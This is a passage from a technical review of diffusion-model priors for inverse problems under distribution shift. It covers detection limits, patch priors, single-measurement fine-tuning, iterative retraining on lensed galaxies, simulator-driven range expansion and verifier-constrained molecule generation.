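Evidence for a proposed discrepancy also doesn't prove that it is the right explanation. In the one-dimensional example, keeping the prior's mean at zero but widening its standard deviation from 1 to 8 raises the evidence by a factor of about 2 × 10¹², so this change too looks far better than the original prior. The signs of compact emission could also come from a different feature that nobody proposed, or from an error in the description of the instrument.

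### Why no detector catches every shift

Any detector that examines one input at a time will miss some large shifts entirely. Suppose a detector accepts 95 per cent of images from the training distribution. Some set of accepted images has a probability of one in a million under that distribution. If all new images come from that set, the total variation distance between the new and old distributions is at least 0.999999, but the detector accepts every new image.

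Some mismatches can be detected only by looking at many images together. For example, if a faulty camera returned almost the same ordinary photograph every time, no single image would be unusual, but a set of them would reveal the repetition.

The best test depends on the shift. If the training data follow N(0, 1) and the new data follow N(8, 1), the most sensitive test at a given false-alarm rate flags large positive values, so it would miss nearly all data from N(−8, 1). Barkley and colleagues' results show a similar effect. If they could have chosen the best noise level for each pair of datasets in advance, SCOPED's AUROC would have risen from 0.892 to 0.944 on average, and from 0.477 to 0.768 for CIFAR-10 against CIFAR-100.

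A mismatch confined to the null space of the measurement operator doesn't change the measurement, so it can't be detected from the measurement alone. Running a detector on the reconstruction doesn't help, because the unmeasured part of the reconstruction comes from the prior. In the correlated pair, suppose the instrument reads 1 for the first coordinate and the true second coordinate is −0.9. The reconstruction is about (1, 0.9), which is a typical sample from the prior, so a detector built for that prior would accept it.

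### A large shift can cause a small error

Detecting that a signal is unusual is different from predicting how wrong its reconstruction will be. Suppose the prior is N(0, 1), the true signal is 8, and two instruments with different amounts of noise both read 8.

| Noise variance | How unusual the reading is | Estimate | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.04 | 7.8 standard deviations from its expected value | 7.7 | 0.3 |
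| 100 | 0.8 standard deviations from its expected value | 0.08 | 7.9 |

The mismatch is easy to detect with the precise instrument, but detection is hardly needed there because the reading corrects the prior. With the noisy instrument, the mismatch goes undetected even though the estimate is almost entirely wrong, and the posterior standard deviation of 1.0 doesn't show the problem either.

The same difference explains why a detector can correctly flag a mismatch that does little harm. A good detector should flag human faces as unfamiliar to the model trained on bedrooms, yet that model reconstructed randomly masked faces almost as well as a model trained on faces did.

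A smaller distance between distributions doesn't guarantee a smaller error either. Shoushtari and colleagues estimated from masked measurements that the artwork-face model was closer to the human-face model than the animal-face model was. But the animal model did better at filling in masked human faces, reaching 25.84 decibels compared with 25.49 for the artwork model. It also did better on the easier task, by 0.4 decibels.

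## Changing the prior to cover what it missed

Exact reweighting cannot extend a prior's support, so repairing a wrong prior requires information it lacked. Score alignment gets this information from extra measurements, and PIVOT from a scientist's hypothesis about the error. Other methods weaken the assumptions about images, rely on how a network generalises, collect many observations, run new simulations, or use a program that rejects invalid outputs.

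### Patches instead of whole images

A patch-based diffusion prior learns what small squares of an image look like but not how distant squares relate to each other. If it treats the n patches of an image as independent, its density is the product

p_patch(x) = p_1(x_1) p_2(x_2) ⋯ p_n(x_n),

and its score consists of the patches' scores placed side by side.

Suppose in every training image the left and right halves are either both bright or both dark, with equal probability. A whole-image prior gives zero probability to an image with one bright half and one dark half. A prior that treats the halves as separate patches gives each of the four combinations a probability of one quarter. The patch prior's support includes every arrangement of patches seen in training, but still excludes images with a metal implant if no training patch contained one.

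Widening the support can also make estimates less accurate, as the correlated pair from the earlier example shows. An exact reading of 8 for the first coordinate gave an estimate of 7.2 ± 0.44 for the second. With a prior that treats the coordinates as separate patches, the correlation is ignored and the estimate is 0 ± 1. Dropping the correlation removes an error of 7.2 if the true second coordinate is 0, but increases the error from 0.8 to 8 if the true value is 8.

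Training on patches also makes more use of a small training set. A 256 × 256 pixel image contains 37,249 overlapping patches of 64 × 64 pixels. These patches are far from independent, but they provide much more variety than a single whole image does.

Wang and Bouman report that patch-based priors perform better on OOD measurements because they weaken correlations across the image. They add that the patch size controls how far the prior is relaxed, and that existing methods don't infer the right size from the measurement. These priors can correct only wrong assumptions about global structure, and they can't supply the missing content of a large hole. In the largest hole that Jia and colleagues tested, a 64-pixel patch near the middle would contain no visible pixels, so a prior that treats patches independently would fill it with any familiar texture.

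### Fine-tuning on a single measurement

A network can also change its weights while it reconstructs an image. Barbano, Denker and colleagues (2023), in *Steerable Conditional Diffusion for Out-of-Distribution Adaptation in Medical Image Reconstruction*, do this with one measurement and no clean images from the new distribution. At each noise level, their method (SCD) works as follows:

1. Compute the denoised estimate x̂_0 and adjust it slightly to fit the measurement.
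2. Take a few gradient steps on a small set of added weights to reduce ‖Ax̂_0 − y‖².
3. Compute a new estimate with the updated weights, fit it to the measurement again, and move to the next noise level.

The original weights stay fixed. Each weight matrix W becomes W + αBCᵀ, where B and C each have r columns and α scales the change. For a 512 × 512 matrix and r = 4, this adds 4,096 adjustable numbers to the 262,144 fixed ones. C starts at zero, so the network initially behaves as before. Barbano and colleagues chose such a small update to make the network less likely to fit the noise in the measurement.

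*Deep Diffusion Image Prior for Efficient OOD Adaptation in 3D Inverse Problems* (Chung and Ye, 2024) connects SCD to an older method, the deep image prior. That method feeds fixed random noise into an untrained network and adjusts the weights until the output fits the measurement. It works because such networks tend to produce natural-looking images before they fit noise. SCD does something similar at its highest noise level, but it starts from pretrained weights and continues at lower noise levels.

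The comparison exposed an inconsistency in SCD, which adjusted the estimate once when tuning the weights but several times when sampling. Using five adjustments for both raised the PSNR from 35.43 to 36.31 decibels. Chung and Ye call the general method the deep diffusion image prior (DDIP). They trained a network on artificial ellipses and used it with three solvers to reconstruct human CT scans from few angles. Unlike DPS, the solvers DDS and DDNM correct the denoised estimate without differentiating through the network.

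| Solver | Fixed prior, PSNR in decibels | Fine-tuned prior, PSNR in decibels |
|---|---|---|
| DDS | 31.37 | 36.31 |
| DDNM | 30.69 | 36.07 |
| DPS | 23.49 | 31.32 |

The gains varied more in tests on three-dimensional scans and on MRI. The third column of the next table gives the best result from a diffusion solver with a fixed prior.

| Training images and target | Total variation | Best fixed diffusion prior | SCD | DDIP |
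|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ellipses, human CT | 25.35 | 28.92 | 32.91 | 33.13 |
| Ellipses, brain MRI | 23.89 | 27.30 | 26.00 | 27.46 |
| Brain MRI, knee MRI | 24.64 | 28.36 | 29.01 | 29.11 |

DDIP's PSNR was 4.2 decibels higher than that of the best fixed-prior method in CT, but less than one decibel higher in each MRI test. PSNR understates the gain on brain scans. DPS, the fixed-prior method with the highest PSNR there, had a structural similarity of only 0.394, compared with 0.647 for DDIP (1 is a perfect match).

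Tuning separate weights for every slice takes 90 seconds per slice, or more than six hours for a scan of 256 slices. Chung and Ye therefore developed a version that shares one set of weights across the whole scan and tunes them on a random selection of slices at each step. It was at least ten times faster and also more accurate. They attribute the better accuracy to the broader information in many slices. Sharing may also limit overfitting, because neighbouring slices have similar anatomy but different noise.

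*PET Image Reconstruction Using Deep Diffusion Image Prior* (2025) extends the approach to positron emission tomography, which maps a radioactive tracer in the body. *Regularizing INR with diffusion prior self-supervised 3D reconstruction of neutron computed tomography* (2026) uses the three-dimensional version for scans made with neutrons.

### What fine-tuning changes in the null space

A measurement can't say how its null space should change, so the network has to determine that. Let J be the matrix of derivatives of x̂_0 with respect to the adjustable weights. A small gradient step of size h changes the estimate by approximately

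−2h JJᵀAᵀ(Ax̂_0 − y).

Without JJᵀ, this would be an ordinary correction toward the measurement, with no component in the null space. The matrix JJᵀ describes which pixels change together when the weights change, and it can spread the correction into the null space.

Suppose a network with one adjustable weight estimates both coordinates of a signal as 0, and the instrument measures only the first, as 8. Adjusting the weight to fit this measurement also moves the second estimate, to 8 if the weight shifts both outputs equally or to −8 if it shifts them by equal amounts in opposite directions. Both results fit the measurement exactly. The gain on human CT suggests that the ellipse-trained network linked pixels in a useful way, but nothing in the fine-tuning loss guarantees this for another instrument or object.

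Fine-tuning also works only if the error shows up in the measurement. If the mismatch lies entirely in the null space and the estimate already fits the measurement, the gradient is zero and the weights don't change. Wang and Bouman note that these methods perform best when the prior and the observation conflict.

When there is a conflict, the methods risk overfitting. For m readings with noise variance η², the true image has a squared misfit of about mη², so a misfit far below that means the method has fitted the noise. Wang and Bouman warn that avoiding this takes careful tuning. Low-rank weights and a small number of gradient steps reduce the risk but don't set a reliable stopping point. Chung and Ye also keep the weights fixed during the first and last 40 time steps, because changing them then made reconstructions worse.

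Wang and Bouman's earlier objection was that the tuned network may no longer represent a coherent prior. Tuning can break two conditions that such a prior must satisfy. First, a score is a gradient, so its matrix of derivatives must be symmetric. For a linear denoiser D(x) = Mx, this means M must be symmetric, but adding BCᵀ to M generally breaks the symmetry. Second, the scores at different noise levels must come from the same clean distribution with different amounts of noise added. SCD keeps changing the weights as the noise falls, so the scores it uses at different levels need not correspond to the same clean distribution.

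An ordinary trained network also meets these conditions only approximately, but the denoising loss pushes it toward a valid score, whereas the fine-tuning loss only rewards agreement with the measurement. Fine-tuning can therefore improve a reconstruction while making the spread of repeated samples useless as an estimate of posterior uncertainty.

### Retraining on many observations

With thousands of observations, researchers can retrain the whole prior on posterior samples, then repeat the process with the new prior. Barco and colleagues tested this on the handwritten digits described earlier and on galaxies seen through a gravitational lens, a massive object that bends their light. For the galaxies, they trained the starting prior on 10,459 telescope images of elliptical galaxies, but drew the true signals from a diffusion model trained on 10,000 simulated spiral galaxies.

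The elliptical galaxies in the starting images were smooth, lacked the sharp structure of the spiral galaxies and had different colours. Their images also contained telescope blur and noise. In each of ten rounds, Barco and colleagues drew one posterior sample for each of 10,240 new observations and trained a new network on those samples.

Later reconstructions recovered rings and small satellite galaxies that the starting prior had missed, and their measured roundness moved closer to the truth. To compare the learned and true distributions, Barco and colleagues divided image space into 100 regions and counted the samples from each distribution in each region. Identical distributions would give an average χ² of 99. After ten rounds, the value was 128 for observations with a noise level of 0.5 and 141 for those with a noise level of 1.

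For identical distributions, this statistic has a standard deviation of about 14, so the final priors were roughly two and three standard deviations from a perfect match. Retraining corrected most of the visible bias, mainly in the first round, but left a detectable difference.

In the opposite direction, starting with a spiral prior and observing elliptical galaxies, the reconstructions were good after six rounds, although those observations contained less information. Barco and colleagues suggest that forgetting features is easier than learning new ones. This is consistent with exact expectation-maximisation, where the growth factor can quickly suppress a common feature that the data contradict but needs many rounds to amplify a rare one. Tests on two pairs of galaxy collections don't establish how different a starting prior can be before the method fails.

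The test was easier than real astronomy in that the model that generated the true galaxies had the same architecture as the one that learned them, and the lens was known exactly. But it was harder in that every observation used the same lens. Exact updates can't correct the null space of a single fixed A, so any improvement there had to come from sampling errors or the network's generalisation. Real lenses vary, which would provide more information, but astronomers would also have to infer the shape of each one.

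The method also requires a lot of computation. Training one galaxy network took about 20 hours on a single GPU, and drawing 10,240 samples would take about as long, so ten rounds of both require roughly 400 GPU-hours.

### Simulating outside the original range

A simulator can supply examples that no observation or earlier training set contained. Xu, Sato and Li (2026), in *Active Diffusion-Based Inference for Ill-Posed Inverse Problems under Incomplete Priors*, use this when physicists know how parameters produce an observation but don't know which range of parameters to simulate. Their basic method has four steps:

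1. Choose a starting range, simulate observations from it, and train a conditional diffusion model to generate parameters from observations.
2. Give the model the real observation and compute the variance of the parameters it generates.
3. If the total variance exceeds a threshold, enlarge the range to include those parameters, run new simulations there, and continue training.
4. Repeat until the variance falls below the threshold.

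Xu and colleagues tested the approach on simulated particle collisions, where six parameters describe how two kinds of quark share a particle's momentum. All six true values lay outside the starting ranges.

| Parameter | Starting range | True value | Final estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| N_u | 0 to 1 | 2.0 | 1.92 |
| a_u | −1 to 0 | 0.6 | 0.65 |
| b_u | 0 to 1 | −0.5 | −0.53 |
| N_d | 0 to 1 | 1.5 | 1.41 |
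| a_d | 0 to 1 | −0.4 | −0.42 |
| b_d | 0 to 1 | 1.8 | 1.80 |

Every true value was within three posterior standard deviations of its estimate. The new simulations took most of the training time, at about 2.6 seconds per step compared with 0.03 seconds for updating the network.

### Why a wrong answer can have low variance

Before the training range expanded, the particle models produced wider posteriors for parameters outside it than for familiar ones. Xu and colleagues argue that this must happen whenever the true parameters lie outside the training range. This is false in general, and they acknowledge later in the paper that a diffusion model can extrapolate with too little variance.

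The earlier uniform prior on [−1, 1] gives a counterexample. With measurement noise of variance 1, a reading of 0 gives a posterior standard deviation of 0.54. A reading of 8 gives only 0.14, because the posterior concentrates near the upper limit. The exact posterior becomes narrower when the true value lies outside the prior's range.

A learned model has even more freedom, because training doesn't constrain its output for observations outside the training support. For such an observation, one network could generate widely scattered parameters, and another with the same training loss could return the same wrong value every time.

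A correct posterior can also have a large variance. In a second test by Xu and colleagues, the model is given z = x² + y² and must generate all points (x, y) that could have produced it. They trained it on points within a distance of 2 from the origin, then gave it z = 25, for which the correct answer is the whole circle of radius 5. Points spread evenly around a circle of radius r have a total variance of r², so the correct posterior has a variance of 25. The exact posterior under the training prior would gather near the circle of radius 2 and have a variance of about 4, so any threshold that flagged it for high variance would also flag the correct posterior.

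Xu and colleagues therefore also propose training several models from different random starting weights and checking whether they agree. On the circle problem, they used four models and measured the average Wasserstein distance between their outputs:

| Observation and training range | Average distance between models |
|---|---|
| z = 4, inside the range | 0.12 |
| z = 25, before expansion | 3.00 |
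| z = 25, after expansion | 0.19 |

Disagreement is a better signal here because all four models should return the same circle, however large it is. After expansion, the average error in a generated point's distance from the origin fell from 1.28 to 0.03. The procedure also worked with other generators, including a normalizing flow whose average error fell from 107 to 0.08.

Models can agree and still be wrong, since networks with the same architecture can extrapolate in the same wrong way. If a simulator is available, another test is to simulate an observation from each inferred set of parameters and compare it with the real one. For example, a point on the circle of radius 2 would produce z = 4, so it couldn't explain an observation of z = 25.

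Even this test can miss a gap in support. Suppose the training range includes only points with positive x, out to a radius of 6, and the true point is (−5, 0). The models could all return the right half of the circle of radius 5. Their outputs would match, and every point would reproduce z = 25, but the true point would be missing. Only outside knowledge or another measurement could reveal the missing half.

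Xu and colleagues also argue that repeated expansion eventually includes the true parameters. This argument requires each expansion to move in a useful direction. An exact posterior confined to the old range would produce only points inside it, so the range would never grow. In the circle test, the networks' errors helped because they put most of the samples outside the original disc.

### Using a checker to expand a molecular model

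For some problems, a program called a verifier can reject bad outputs even when nobody has examples of all the good ones. In chemistry, for example, it can reject a molecule whose atoms are too close together. De Santi, Protopapas and colleagues (2026) use a verifier to make a generator sample more often from sparse regions of its distribution in *Verifier-Constrained Flow Expansion for Discovery Beyond the Data*. Their method, Flow Expander, works with both flow-matching and diffusion models.

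A strong verifier accepts exactly the valid outputs. With one, the goal is a uniform distribution over everything the verifier accepts. Most real verifiers are weak, meaning that they reject only some invalid outputs, so a uniform distribution would include many bad ones. The local version of Flow Expander therefore keeps the new distribution q close to the original model p:

maximise H(q) − κ KL(q‖p), with every sample accepted by the verifier.

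Here H(q) is the entropy, which measures how widely q spreads its probability, and κ controls how strongly the original model holds it back. Completing the KL divergence as in the earlier reward problem gives the solution

q*(x) ∝ p(x)^(κ/(1+κ)) on the accepted set.

Raising a density to a power below one flattens it. Suppose a valid molecule has one millionth the density of a common one. At κ = 9, the exponent is 0.9 and the ratio rises to only four millionths, but at κ = 1/9, the exponent is 0.1 and the ratio rises to a quarter.

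Wang and Bouman warn that flattening a high-dimensional prior can move it away from its typical samples and produce unrealistic ones. For example, raising a standard normal density in 3,072 dimensions to the power 0.9 changes the typical sample length from 55.4 to 58.4. The original lengths vary by only about 0.7, so even this mild flattening moves most samples outside the region where the original samples lie. The verifier then has to remove the unrealistic samples, and a weak verifier will miss some of them.

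Flow Expander alternates between two kinds of fine-tuning:

1. An expansion step moves samples toward lower density. For the uniform target, its reward gradient is −∇log p_t(x), using the model's current score. The local version adds a term that pulls the model back toward the original one.
2. A projection step rewards accepted outputs and penalises rejected ones.

The expansion step works at many noise levels and can give little weight to the lowest ones, where the score may grow without limit. It still depends on the learned score in sparse regions, where that score is least reliable.

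### What the expansion theorem covers

De Santi and colleagues prove that exact updates approach the best possible value of their objective. Let Q* be the optimal distribution of sampling paths and Q_pre that of the original model. After K rounds, the remaining gap is at most

(Λ/K) KL(Q*‖Q_pre),

where Λ is the total weight on the noise levels. The bound is useful only if the KL divergence is finite, which excludes targets with new support. Each exact update is also just a reweighting of the previous path distribution. Flow Expander can make a model's effective support larger by raising tiny probabilities, but its theorem doesn't show that it can discover regions the model excludes.

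A second theorem shows that approximate updates converge in the limit if the systematic error vanishes, the random errors stay under control, and the step sizes shrink at a suitable rate. It also assumes that the log density ratio between each new model and the original stays bounded, which again rules out new support. Neither theorem guarantees that a molecule accepted by a weak verifier is chemically valid.

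De Santi and colleagues tested the local version on two molecule generators. Their verifier rejected any molecule with two atoms less than 0.975 ångströms apart. They measured diversity with the Vendi score, which estimates the effective number of distinct samples. On a generator trained on drug-like molecules, they compared the method with FDC, which expands a model without a verifier:

| Model | Diversity | Valid molecules |
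|---|---|---|
| Original | 476 | 72% |
| FDC | 508 | 66% |
| Flow Expander without projection | 519 | 74% |
| Flow Expander | 529 | 82% |

On smaller molecules, Flow Expander increased diversity from 89 to 100. FDC reached 103, but only 69 per cent of its molecules were valid, compared with 81 per cent for Flow Expander.

The validity score combined a standard chemistry check with the same minimum-distance rule that the verifier used, so some of the improvement may come from training directly on part of the test. However, removing the projection step lowered both validity and diversity on the drug-like molecules.

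The diversity score compares generated molecules with one another, not with the training set. A higher score could come either from generating new kinds of molecule or from giving more probability to rare training examples. To distinguish between these explanations, researchers would need to measure each accepted molecule's distance from its nearest training example and test the molecule's validity with a check not used in fine-tuning.
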